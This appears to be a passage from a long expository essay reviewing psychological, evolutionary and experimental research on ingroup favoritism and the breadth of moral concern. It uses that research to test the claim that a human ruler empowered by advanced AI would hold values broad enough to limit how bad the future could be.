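# Ingroup favoritism and the breadth of moral concern: what is universal, what varies, and what a ruler's values would leave out

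## What ingroup favoritism and the moral circle are, and why a ruler's values raise the question

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to give more to members of one's own group than to other people, trust them more, or cooperate with them more readily. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have found some form of it nearly everywhere they have looked, in laboratories, villages and national surveys. In related work, researchers study whether people's moral concern stops at the family or the nation, or extends to foreigners, animals, people not yet born and perhaps artificial minds.

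Suppose a woman has $100 to divide between two people who have each lost a roof in a storm. One is her neighbor, and the other is a foreigner she will never meet. She gives the neighbor $80 and the foreigner $20. The neighbor belongs to her ingroup, the people she counts as part of her own group, and the foreigner belongs to an outgroup. Her uneven split is ingroup favoritism. It would be outgroup hostility only if she were willing to harm the foreigner, say by paying to have his other aid cancelled, rather than just help him less. Ethnocentrism is a broader habit of judging and treating other groups by the standards of one's own group, and preferring one's own. She would show it if she blamed the foreigner's people for their losses because they don't build houses the way hers do.

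Everett, Faber and colleagues (2015), in *Economic games and social neuroscience methods can help elucidate the psychology*, define parochial altruism as costly help to the ingroup combined with hostility to outgroups. Some authors use the term for ingroup favoritism alone, so it helps to check which part a given study measured. The term is also associated with the hypothesis that kindness within groups and aggression between them evolved together. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, trace this hypothesis back to Darwin.

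The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person treats as mattering morally. The philosopher Peter Singer made the image famous in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Someone whose circle includes dogs sees a dog's pain as a reason in itself not to kick it, while someone whose circle excludes them sees only the owner's feelings and property as reasons. Singer argues that the circle should include every being that can suffer, with equal consideration for equal interests, and that it has widened over time, but one can use the concept without accepting either claim. Researchers also speak of moral expansiveness, which covers both how wide a person's circle is and how much concern each kind of being in it receives.

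### Less weight, no weight and negative weight

Ranking some beings above others, giving some no weight at all, and wanting some to suffer are different attitudes, but people often confuse them in arguments. A being's weight is how much its interests count in someone's decisions, compared with that person's own interests. Psychologists already use a similar idea. *The influence of social preferences and reputational concerns on intergroup prosocial behaviour* (2015) describes an account of favoritism in which people place a higher positive value on what happens to ingroup members than on what happens to outsiders.

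Here are four imaginary people, with invented weights:

| | Self | Neighbor | Foreigner | Hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada ranks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Ben excludes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl wishes harm | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Dina is impartial among humans | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A person who gives some being weight *w* will pay a cost *c* to bring it a benefit *b* whenever *w* × *b* is greater than *c*. So Ada will spend $1 on the foreigner if he gains more than $10 from it. Ben will spend nothing on him, however much he would gain. Carl will spend $1 to make him lose more than $10. All three rank the neighbor above the foreigner and would show up in an experiment as favoring their ingroup, so favoring the ingroup does not imply excluding outsiders or wishing them harm.

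A person can be unbiased between groups without having a wide moral circle. Dina shows no favoritism, but compared with Ada, she treats the foreigner no better and the hen worse.

The differences grow as help gets cheaper. If a benefit worth $100 to the foreigner cost only a cent, Ada would provide it without a second thought, and Ben still wouldn't. Ben's indifference is not harmless either: he will take anything from the foreigner that is of the slightest use to him. (Ada will do some of this too. A weight of 0.1 lets her impose a $5 loss on him for a $1 gain to herself.)

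Real people also keep promises and follow rules that no set of weights captures, and some care mainly about the gap between what they get and what others get. *Preferences, trust, and performance in youth business groups* (2021) sorted members of such groups into altruistic, egalitarian, selfish and spiteful types, according to how they treated insiders and outsiders. Altruistic, selfish and spiteful correspond roughly to positive, zero and negative weight. Selfish types were the most common, though less so when people dealt with their own group. Spiteful types were rare, though a few groups had more of them. People classed as selfish may still give others a small positive weight, because refusing to give up $1 so that another person gets $3 shows only that the weight is below one third.

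### Ingroup love without outgroup hate

The older view was that favoritism and hostility go together in practice. William Graham Sumner, whose 1906 book set out the concept of ethnocentrism, held that loyalty inside the group and hatred of outsiders grow from the same conflicts over scarce resources. Gordon Allport disagreed in 1954, arguing that attachment to one's own group comes first and can coexist with feelings toward outsiders that range from mild liking to loathing.

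The psychologist Marilynn Brewer sided with Allport, and her distinction between "ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" now organizes much of the field. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, drew on her study with Donald Campbell of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. But the correlation between how highly a group thought of itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was about .00, so one did not predict the other. "We have our ways and they have their ways," one informant said. Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, describe the same result in a sample of 186 small-scale societies, where hostility toward other ethnic groups was not correlated with the sense of belonging to one's own.

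These comparisons are between whole groups, so they don't show what motivates any one person. To separate the two motives in individuals, an experimenter needs a baseline condition with no groups. *An experiment on individual 'parochial altruism'* (Corr and colleagues, 2015) included one. In a game where players could pay into a common pot, the contribution rate was .256 when there were no groups, .400 when players faced insiders and .258 when they faced outsiders. Players therefore treated outsiders about the same as people in the baseline condition and gave more to insiders. The design is the right one, but the study was small (110 people), the insider effect only approached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the pattern was less clear in a second game, about trust.

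Favoritism can still do harm. An employer who bends the rules for friends' children shuts out other people's children without wishing them ill, and *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that unequal treatment arises at least as easily from helping insiders as from harming outsiders. Love of the ingroup also sometimes comes with hatred of an outgroup. Brewer expected the two to occur together when people see an outgroup as a threat, and cited research in South Africa in which Black respondents who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, but not of English-speaking whites. Some people seem to be hostile even without a threat. In *Groupy and Non-Groupy Behavior*, Kranton, Pease and colleagues (2016) found that 20% of their subjects, when paired with an outgroup member, gave up some of their own income in ways that reduced the pair's total. These subjects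 look like Carl, although a strong wish to end up with more than the other person could produce the same choices.

### The claim about rulers

These distinctions matter to a dispute about AI and concentrated power. If advanced AI let one person or a small group take lasting control of a society or the world, the future would depend heavily on the values of a few powerholders, the people whose values help decide how society's resources are used. Some writers think this would turn out tolerably well. The claim to be tested is that any human ruler shares enough ordinary values to limit how bad the future could be.

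Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, gives a version of it. (CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what a person would want if they knew more and had time to reflect.) Habryka writes that even people we call evil have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty, and that the vast majority of humans, once secure and well informed, would want a world full of flourishing beings. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, makes a similar point about Russian nobles, who exploited their serfs for money. Herd reads this as showing "little weight on others' well-being, not zero or negative weight". With a superintelligent AI to do the work, a ruler would give up almost nothing by being generous, so a little weight could be enough. On both accounts, nearly everyone is Ada in the table's terms, though neither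 author says literally everyone is, and Herd puts the risk of a very bad outcome at 1 to 10%.

The reply is that ordinary values may leave most beings out. A commenter on Habryka's essay imagines a selfish ruler who keeps a small bubble of life around himself and doesn't care whether anyone exists beyond it. That ruler is like Ben, and he could produce an empty or miserable future without being cruel. A person can also be like Ada toward foreigners but like Ben toward hens, future people or artificial minds. Herd lists a failure to recognize sentient AI among the mistakes that a basically good ruler might make. Tom Davidson's essay *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) contains the premises of both sides, that most humans like happiness, love, games and friendship, and that humans "still vary massively in how moral they are".

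### What "universal" can mean

Both sides appeal to what humans have in common, so their arguments depend a good deal on what counts as a common human trait. Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, distinguishes traits that appear in all known populations from those that appear in most, and notes that a universal disposition need not produce universal behavior. The Northern Aché of Paraguay have no lullabies, apparently because they lost them after their population collapsed several times, but nobody concludes that they lack the psychology behind lullabies. For moral concern, "common to humans" can mean three things.

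Experiments that report the spread of choices as well as the mean tend to show that ingroup favoritism is not present in every individual. In one of the groups in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (2019), 66% of 73 people gave more to their own group than to neutral people, 22% gave equally to both, and 12% gave more to the neutral people. *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025), a study conducted with a mentoring programme, found that 68% of participants treated people from their own centre and from another centre alike, while the rest split evenly between favoring insiders and favoring outsiders. But someone who ignores one boundary may care a great deal about another, such as family or nation.

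A trait may instead be present on average in every society. Population surveys and experiments repeated across countries can test that, as can fieldwork in the societies it covers. But a society's average can be well above zero even when many of its members score zero.

A trait may also be a capacity that circumstances bring out. Hruschka and Henrich describe the Iban of Borneo, who once took the heads of outsiders but regarded killing a fellow member as a transgression on the order of incest. Two centuries later, most of them work alongside members of formerly hostile groups, and many also think of themselves as Malaysians. The boundary they drew changed in that time, though their capacity for drawing one presumably didn't. Studies of children, experiments that vary the situation, and histories provide evidence about capacities. Evolutionary models provide it only indirectly, by working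 out whether a capacity could have evolved. Claims about traits in this sense are also the hardest to refute, since a defender can always say that the right circumstances haven't arrived.

The claim about rulers can't rest on averages, because any particular ruler may differ from the average person. It requires that nearly everyone who might gain power has some minimal concern for others, or that they have the capacity for it and there is some reason to think that holding power would bring it out. Studies and histories of powerful people are the most direct evidence on whether power has that effect, but the cases are few and were not selected at random.

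### Words, costly choices and effect sizes

Hruschka and Henrich list four kinds of measurement: attitudes that people report, choices in hypothetical scenarios, choices with real money, and behavior outside the study. Respondents give up little in the first two. A person can sincerely say that a hen matters a great deal without settling how much she would pay to spare it a cage. Her rating therefore shows where she places the hen relative to other beings, but not how much she would give up for it.

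Choices that cost people money come closer to showing what they value. In economic games, one option is best for a selfish player, so a player who picks another must have some other motive, as Everett and colleagues explain. But the stakes are usually small and the situation is artificial. Some games also mix two causes of favoritism, which *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) separates. People may help insiders because they care more about them (a preference) or because they expect insiders to return the favor (a belief). In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other receives it, so the player dividing it can expect little in return. A ruler with secure power would be in much the same position, so preferences matter more than beliefs for the question about rulers.

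To compare results across such different measures, researchers use the effect size *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary. If people give $6 on average to insiders and $5 to outsiders, and the standard deviation is $3, then *d* is (6 − 5) / 3, or about 0.33. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Even with a medium effect, the amounts given to insiders and outsiders overlap a lot. If the distributions are bell-shaped and *d* is 0.5, a randomly chosen gift to an insider is larger than a randomly chosen gift to an outsider about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

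Because *d* compares averages, it can't be used to tell how many people produce the gap. A $1 difference could mean that everyone gives insiders a dollar more, or that one person in five gives them $5 more while the other four treat everyone alike. *d* also doesn't measure whether the people who give outsiders the least give them a little or nothing.

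## Evolutionary models of why people favor their own group

Helping others to one's own disadvantage, and especially risking death to fight for them, seems like a habit that natural selection should remove. Researchers have three main explanations for how such habits could survive: war between groups, relatives living near each other, and the value of a good reputation among people one depends on. The explanations differ on whether kindness to insiders comes with hostility to outsiders, so they are relevant to what one should expect of a ruler.

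### War between groups

In the best-known model, from *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the economists Choi and Bowles (2007) simulated foragers living in 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation. Every forager inherits one trait that makes it altruistic or nonaltruistic and another that makes it parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their group at a loss to themselves. Parochial foragers are hostile to other groups, while tolerant ones will deal with them peacefully.

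An altruist pays 0.01 into a common project that produces 0.02, and all 26 members share the product equally. The altruist's own share is less than 0.001, so contributing is a personal loss, though the group gains. Tolerant foragers earn 0.001 from each tolerant member of a group they meet in peace. If half of that group is tolerant, this comes to 13 × 0.001 = 0.013. Leaving aside the common project's benefits, which everyone receives, the four types then do as follows in peacetime:

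| Type | Pays for the project | Gains from outsiders | Total | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant nonaltruist | 0 | 0.013 | 0.013 | No |
| Tolerant altruist | −0.01 | 0.013 | 0.003 | No |
| Parochial nonaltruist | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Parochial altruist | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 | Yes |

Foragers have children in proportion to their payoffs, so in permanent peace the tolerant nonaltruists would take over.

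War can reverse this. Each generation, every group meets another, and the chance of a hostile meeting is 1 minus the product of the two groups' tolerant shares. If 80% of one group and 50% of the other are tolerant, the chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Only parochial altruists fight, and a hostile meeting becomes a war with a probability equal to the gap between the two groups' shares of them. If those shares are 50% and 30%, one hostile meeting in five becomes a war. A war kills 14% of the fighters on both sides and ends in either a draw or a win for the stronger group. If the stronger group wins, the share of the losing group's survivors who die too is 2.5 times the gap, or half in this example, and the winners' children take their places. With a gap of 40 points, nobody on the losing side would survive.

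Neither altruism nor parochialism spreads without the other. Altruists in a tolerant population bear the costs of helping but have no wars to help their group win. Parochial nonaltruists start quarrels and lose the gains from peaceful contact, but won't fight for their group. Even when the traits occur together, a parochial altruist would usually leave more descendants as another type, because the risk of dying outweighs the improved odds of victory. Parochial altruists still spread because the people who gain from their sacrifices are mostly parochial altruists too. Evenly matched groups avoid war, so most wars set a group with many parochial altruists against a group with few.

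The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. In the peaceful state, 4% of people were parochial altruists and 24% of meetings were hostile. Most people in the peaceful state were tolerant nonaltruists, who got along with outsiders for their own benefit rather than out of generosity.

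Researchers disagree about how well this model fits prehistory. The warlike state needs only 3.6% of the population to die in war each generation, less than a third of the estimate that Choi and Bowles took from archaeology and ethnography. But larger groups or more migration between groups make parochial altruists rarer, and Rusch and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on how frequent and brutal ancestral conflicts were. Rusch (2014) extended the model in *The Two Sides of Warfare* and found that altruism evolved more readily for defending the group than for attacking others.

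### Neighbors with colored tags

Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006) describes a simulation in which favoritism evolves without war. Agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 sites. Each has one of four colors and inherits two rules, one for whether to help neighbors of its own color and one for whether to help neighbors of other colors. The rules allow four strategies: help everyone (humanitarian), help nobody (selfish), help only one's own color (ethnocentric), and help only other colors (traitorous).

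Each agent starts a round with a 12% chance of reproducing. Helping a neighbor lowers that chance by 1 percentage point, and receiving help raises it by 3. Suppose a red ethnocentric agent has four neighbors: two red ethnocentrics, one blue ethnocentric and one blue humanitarian. It helps the two reds, which subtracts 2 points, and gets help from both of them and from the blue humanitarian, which adds 9. Its chance is therefore 12 − 2 + 9 = 19%. A humanitarian in the same spot would help all four neighbors and end up with 17%, and a selfish agent would help none and end up with 21%.

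Selfish agents therefore do best in a single round. They do worse over time because children settle on empty sites next to their parents and, apart from rare mutations, inherit their color and rules. A selfish agent's family soon fills the neighborhood, where nobody helps anybody and everyone's chance of reproducing is back at 12%. Inside an ethnocentric patch, each agent gives and receives help four times and has a 20% chance. Humanitarian agents do equally well inside their own patches but worse at borders with ethnocentric ones. If a humanitarian and an ethnocentric agent of different colors are neighbors, and each has three other neighbors of its own kind, the humanitarian's chance is 12 + 9 − 4 = 17%. The ethnocentric agent, which receives help across the border but gives none, has a chance of 12 + 12 − 3 = 21%. By the end of the runs, about three-quarters of the agents were ethnocentric,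 compared with the one-quarter expected by chance.

Agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model cannot attack anyone. "Ethnocentric" agents are those that refuse to help outsiders, so they are more like Ben, who gives the foreigner no weight, than like Carl, who wants the foreigner to lose.

Cooperation can evolve without favoritism. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism* (2015) reports that even more cooperation evolves when the groups are removed from the model, and that Hammond and Axelrod's findings depend on their assumptions about geography. Living next to relatives is enough to sustain helping, and the colors mainly restrict who gets help.

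### Reputation without hostility

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed an explanation called bounded generalized reciprocity, which requires neither war nor a grid. As Everett and colleagues summarize it, people evolved to trust members of their own group in general, they want a cooperative reputation among those members, and they expect someone in the group, not necessarily the person they helped, to help them in return. A villager who helps mend a neighbor's roof may get help with the harvest from someone else. Outsiders aren't part of this exchange, so people gain nothing by helping them but also have no reason to hurt them.

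*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) suggests that indirect reciprocity stops at the group's edge partly because memory is limited. Knowing that someone refused to help is not enough to judge them fairly, because the person they refused may have deserved it. Keeping track of the histories of group members is easier than doing so for everybody. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (2012) presents a formal model in which favoritism emerges when people share information about reputations within their groups.

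If reputation is the motive, favoritism should disappear when recipients don't know that the person choosing belongs to their group. Yamagishi and Mifune tested this with a dictator game, described in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*. The bias vanished when the dictator knew the recipient's group but the recipient did not know the dictator's. In *Adaptive foundation of group-based reciprocity*, 89 people each responded to a partner who had already cooperated fully, and they also favored insiders only when both players knew each other's group.

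Both experiments used artificial groups or strangers. But in Makimura and Yamagishi's *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, which studied groups whose members interacted with one another, favoritism appeared even when only one side controlled the rewards. The reputation account did not predict this. It may therefore better explain how people treat strangers who share their group label than how they treat people they know.

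### Where the accounts disagree

The three accounts lead to different expectations, some of which are inferences from the models rather than predictions their authors made:

| | When the choice is secret | Harm to outsiders | Differences between societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| War (Choi and Bowles) | Favoritism persists | People will pay to inflict it | More favoritism and hostility where war is common, less where groups mix and trade |
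| Local reproduction (Hammond and Axelrod) | Favoritism persists, since agents respond only to color | None, only refusal to help | More favoritism where people stay near their own kind |
| Reputation (Yamagishi and colleagues) | Favoritism disappears | None, unless insiders reward it | More favoritism where people depend on their own group for help |

The secrecy experiments favor the reputation account, but they are small. A 42-nation experiment with public and private choices is a much larger test of it. Fieldwork on war and trade in small-scale societies is relevant to the last column.

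The evidence on harm mostly contradicts the war account, though it doesn't rule out malice. In *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023), 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party played a game against Republicans. Each player had 100 units to keep or spend. A unit spent on cooperation gave every member of the player's three-person group half a unit. A unit spent on harm did the same and also took half a unit from each opponent, so harm cost the player no more than cooperation and benefited the group no more. Players spent 22.5 units on harm when the Republicans could hurt them and 16.6 when they couldn't. Those who valued fellow Democrats more were no more inclined to do harm, and they tended to value Republicans more too (a correlation of .52).

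Players' expectations of others mattered more. Players who expected an attack did more harm, but only when the attack could succeed. The strongest predictor was how much they expected their own side to spend on harm. Predicted spending rose from about 12.5 units among people who expected fellow Democrats to spend little to 26.6 among those who expected them to spend a lot. This fits the view that people attack to protect their group and to act as its other members do, but that view leaves the 16.6 units spent against a harmless opponent largely unexplained. Rusch and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cacault and colleagues in which players hurt a defenseless outgroup although they could have helped their own group equally well without doing so. Yamagishi and Mifune (2016), in *Parochial altruism: does it explain modern human group psychology?*, reviewed earlier laboratory work and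 found mostly negative evidence for costly aggression that is neither retaliation nor a means to something else.

### Measuring altruism and parochialism separately

Most of these experiments can't detect bias in people who are completely selfish. Researchers usually measure bias by comparing what people give to insiders with what they give to outsiders, and completely selfish people give nothing to either, whatever they think of the outgroup.

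Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, found a way around this in five studies with 1,121 participants. They describe a person's preferences as

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

where *x* is the person's own payoff, *x*ᵢ an insider's and *x*ₒ an outsider's. The parameters *α* and *γ* are weights in the sense used earlier: Ada's are 0.5 for the neighbor and 0.1 for the foreigner. To measure altruism, participants divided money between themselves and another person, usually an insider. To measure parochialism, they divided it between an insider and an outsider while their own payment stayed fixed, so selfishness could no longer hide a bias.

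The parochial altruism models assume that altruism and parochialism are two separate preferences. The data were broadly consistent with this assumption. The two measures were unrelated among the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight their neighbors, but in the German and American samples, more altruistic people were less parochial, with correlations of .43 to .62 in size. Choi and Bowles's model doesn't require the traits to occur together in individuals, because it reshuffles them every generation, but it doesn't explain why more altruistic people would be less parochial.

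The evidence also supported a second assumption, that both preferences contribute to harming outsiders. Among 193 fans of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, those who were more altruistic and those who were more parochial spent more on helping their side at the other's expense. Böhm and colleagues found the same among 425 US Democrats and Republicans, who could also help their side without harming the other. But in that study the statistical model explained only 4% of the variation in harm, and the link with altruism was weak. Columbus and colleagues did not find that link in the same game.

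The predictions about conflict had less support. Choi and Bowles's model implies that conflict makes people both more altruistic and more parochial. Of the 111 Nyangatom men in the fourth study, those near a violent border were more altruistic than those in the interior (*d* = 0.40) but no more parochial (*d* = 0.07). In the fifth, 236 Americans were slightly more parochial toward the outgroup they saw as most in conflict with their own (*d* = 0.14), but no more altruistic toward insiders. Neither study randomly assigned people to conflict, so neither can show what conflict causes. The fifth study does expose a gap in the model, in which a person is either parochial toward all outsiders or tolerant of them all. Rusch and Thielmann give the example of someone who dislikes people of another nationality but likes people of another religion, in *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict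 Behavior* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2025).

Across all five studies, about 43% of the measurements came from people who were altruistic and treated insiders and outsiders roughly alike. Another 43% came from the "weakly parochial", who mostly maximized the insider's payoff and gave the outsider's little or no weight. About 8% came from people who were selfish but treated insiders and outsiders roughly alike. The remaining 6% or so included the strongly parochial, who would hold outsiders down even at some cost to insiders, so indifference to outsiders was far more common than malice toward them. But because participants never divided money between themselves and an outsider, the results don't show how much they would give up to help one.

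### Possible, actual and fixed

Choi and Bowles argued only that a warlike predisposition, if one exists, could have evolved together with altruism and war. They had no evidence that the genes in their model exist. Böhm and colleagues report that most scholars now consider the genetic interpretation implausible, but they treat a cultural interpretation, in which preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations, as still open. War, local reproduction and reputation can all produce favoritism, so we can't tell which of them was responsible from the fact that favoritism is found nearly everywhere.

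An evolved bias need not be permanent. Choi and Bowles's simulated population could switch from peaceful to warlike in fewer than 200 generations with no change in its circumstances, and they note that teaching and experience can redirect or override parochialism in real people. A ruler who feared no enemy and needed no allies would have escaped the pressures that reward favoritism in the war and reputation accounts, but also the pressures that reward kindness to insiders. The models can't show which habits he would keep.

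## Experiments with money in modern societies

Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have run hundreds of experiments that directly test how people treat insiders and outsiders by giving participants money and watching what they do with it. The early experiments used small groups of teenagers and students, while more recent ones have included thousands of people in dozens of countries.

### Groups made from nothing

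The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know how little it takes to make people favor a group. *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), by Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, describes experiments in which 14- and 15-year-olds guessed how many dots were on a screen or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each of them privately which group they belonged to, such as the Klee group, but had actually assigned the groups at random. The groups had no history, and the members didn't know who else was in them. Psychologists call these minimal groups.

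Each teenager then divided money between two anonymous people by choosing from a list of paired payments. Suppose one option gives a Klee member 12 and a Kandinsky member 8, and another gives them 15 each. Someone who wants the Klee group to earn as much as possible, or who cares about fairness, will take the second option. Only someone who wants the Klee group to get more than the Kandinsky group will take the first. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas report that the teenagers consistently favored their own group, even when this meant a smaller total payout. But the money wasn't theirs, so their choices don't show that they would have given up anything of their own.

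Later researchers have replicated the result many times, but its size depends on the setup. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarize a review of four decades of studies, which found that bias grows when experimenters make group membership more prominent or encourage loyalty and competition, and shrinks when they emphasize equality. *The minimal group paradigm* (Hartstone and Augoustinos, 1995) reports no significant bias among people divided into three groups instead of two, so the effect may depend partly on having one "us" and one "them".

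Most participants in these studies were university students in rich countries. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, a multi-laboratory project, is designed to broaden the sample to more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. It will also compare bias toward a minimal group with bias toward a first cousin and a compatriot.

### The average of 212 experiments

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu's *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) pooled 212 studies in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders, with an average effect size (*d*) of 0.32. If the distributions are bell-shaped, a randomly chosen insider would get more than a randomly chosen outsider about 59% of the time.

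Favoritism was stronger in games where each player's earnings depend on what the other does (*d* = 0.42) than in games without this dependence, such as the dictator game (*d* = 0.19). *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas* (Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues, 2015) reports from the same analysis that people also expect more cooperation from insiders (*d* = 0.41). So a good part of the favoritism in the first kind of game may come from expecting insiders to cooperate in return. Favoritism is weakest in the dictator game, which is the closest of these games to a secure ruler's position.

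Favoritism was also stronger when both players knew each other's group than when only one did, and stronger when they chose at the same time than when one chose after seeing the other's move. Both patterns fit the reputation account. Balliet and colleagues concluded that people treated insiders better rather than treating outsiders worse, which agrees with Brewer's view that love of the ingroup doesn't require hatred of the outgroup.

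### The 42-nation experiment

Most of this evidence came from a few rich, Western countries. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) covered a wider range, using a trust game in which one player sends money, the experimenters increase the amount, and the other player decides how much to send back. People trusted and repaid compatriots more than foreigners, and men discriminated more than women. In every society, people cooperated more when their reputation was at stake.

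*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, much larger experiment with 18,411 people from nations that hold about 73% of the world's population. Each participant played a form of the prisoner's dilemma once with each of 12 partners. In each game, the player had 10 units and could give the partner any number of them. The experimenters doubled whatever the player gave, and the partner had the same choice. If both gave everything, each would end up with 20 units, and if both gave nothing, each would keep 10. But whatever the partner did, a player earned more by giving less.

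Four of the partners were compatriots, four were foreigners from named countries, and four were strangers of unstated nationality. Half of the decisions with each kind of partner were private. For the other half, the experimenters told participants that their choices would be published online under a nickname.

People gave compatriots more than they gave foreigners and strangers, with an average *d* of 0.22. The difference was positive in all 42 nations and statistically significant in 39. On average, it was 0.29 out of 10 units. Participants gave an average of 4.15 units across all decisions, which implies about 4.34 to a compatriot and 4.05 to anyone else, so outsiders got roughly 93% of what compatriots got. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes of work at the average wage in the participant's country, which makes the difference worth about 43 seconds of work.

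Even a *d* of 0.22 may overstate the effect. It appears to compare the 0.29-unit gap with the standard deviation of the gap across people (1.25 units), not with the standard deviation of the gifts themselves, which was about 3.4 units in a pilot study. Using the pilot figure would give a *d* of less than 0.1, and a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to an outsider only about 52% of the time.

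Romano and colleagues emphasize how little favoritism varied between nations, with a standard deviation of 0.13 units, compared with 1.25 between people in the same nation. On these figures, someone's nationality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in how biased people were. But 0.13 is not small next to an average of 0.29. If nations follow a bell curve, most have a gap somewhere between 0.03 and 0.55 units, which ranges from almost nothing to nearly twice the average. The nations also differed in how much people gave to anyone at all:

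| | Average gift, out of 10 units | Favoritism toward compatriots (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 4.9 | 0.15 |
| United States | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| Venezuela | 4.7 | 0.44 |
| Canada | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| Peru | 4.4 | 0.05 |
| Nigeria | 4.1 | 0.06 |
| China | 3.6 | 0.38 |
| Japan | 3.4 | 0.16 |

Bolivians gave the most and the Japanese the least, and the difference between them was more than five times the average favoritism. A foreigner did better with a typical Bolivian than a Japanese person did with a typical compatriot. To predict how an outsider will fare, then, it can be more useful to know how generous people are in general than how much they favor their own. (Population surveys, such as those in Cappelen et al., *Universalism*, find larger differences between countries in how far altruism extends to outsiders.)

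Favoritism was about the same in private as in public, contrary to what the reputation account predicts. People were slightly more generous when their choices were public, by 0.12 units, but toward everyone. This counts against the account, though not decisively. A nickname of two letters and two numbers carries little reputation, and people who learned to be loyal in public may keep the habit in private. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and these expectations statistically accounted for about a fifth of the favoritism.

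Players showed no sign of hostility toward foreigners, but the prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of hostility because a player can withhold money but can't take any away.

Several theories predict more favoritism where courts and governments are weak, disease is common, or people have few chances to form new relationships. None of these conditions predicted it in the 42 nations, nor did religiosity or the strength of kinship norms. Within nations, the bias was slightly stronger among men and slightly weaker among people with more education. (A companion paper, *Political Ideology, Cooperation, and National Parochialism Across 42 Nations*, compares liberals and conservatives in the same data.)

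### A larger effect in artificial groups

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found what looks like a much stronger effect. They put 1,850 people into minimal groups based on a color task, then had them compete against a member of the other group for a bonus, to make the groups matter more. Each participant then made 58 choices, for real money, between a selfish option and a generous one that cost them a little, gave the other player more, and raised the pair's total. Participants' webcams recorded where they looked.

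The odds that people chose generously were 4.57 times higher when the other person was an insider. At that ratio, someone who is generous to outsiders 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4) would be generous to insiders about 53% of the time. Favoritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a good deal.

An effect this large doesn't require a large difference in how much people care. Suppose the generous option costs 10 points and gives the other player 40. Anyone who values that player's points at more than 0.25 of their own will choose it. Someone who values insiders' points at 0.3 of their own and outsiders' at 0.2 will therefore always help insiders and never outsiders. In the prisoner's dilemma, people could give any amount from 0 to 10, so they could express a small preference by giving slightly more to insiders. The contest for the bonus probably also increased the gap.

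More prosocial participants discriminated more, although the pattern reversed in some countries. Böhm and colleagues, by contrast, found that more altruistic Germans and Americans were less parochial. Much of the difference may come from the method, because these choices, unlike the ones Böhm and colleagues used, can't reveal bias in completely selfish people. Both results can be true, since generous people may have a weaker preference for insiders but be the only ones who reveal it in these choices.

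Eye tracking showed that in 53% of the trials, participants never looked at the label that showed the other player's group. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to know the group of one last player before dividing 100 points, and 55% said yes. Those who said yes gave insiders about 10 points more than outsiders. Among those who said no, a random subset saw the label anyway, and for them the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. So the average favoritism may come largely from people who are interested in group membership, while many others hardly use the information.

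Unlike the 42-nation experiment, this one linked favoritism to national conditions. Favoritism was stronger where governments were less effective, which fits the idea that people rely on their own group when they can't rely on institutions. But it was also stronger in more religious and more individualistic countries, the opposite of what Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup had predicted. It was stronger, too, where people lose fewer years of healthy life to illness. They count this as support, but the correlation seems to run in the wrong direction. They also cite *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism*, a trust experiment with 3,236 people in 17 societies, as a case of more discrimination under stable institutions. With only 20 countries, some with fewer than 80 participants, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's correlations are weak evidence about why nations differ.

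### Not all foreigners are treated alike

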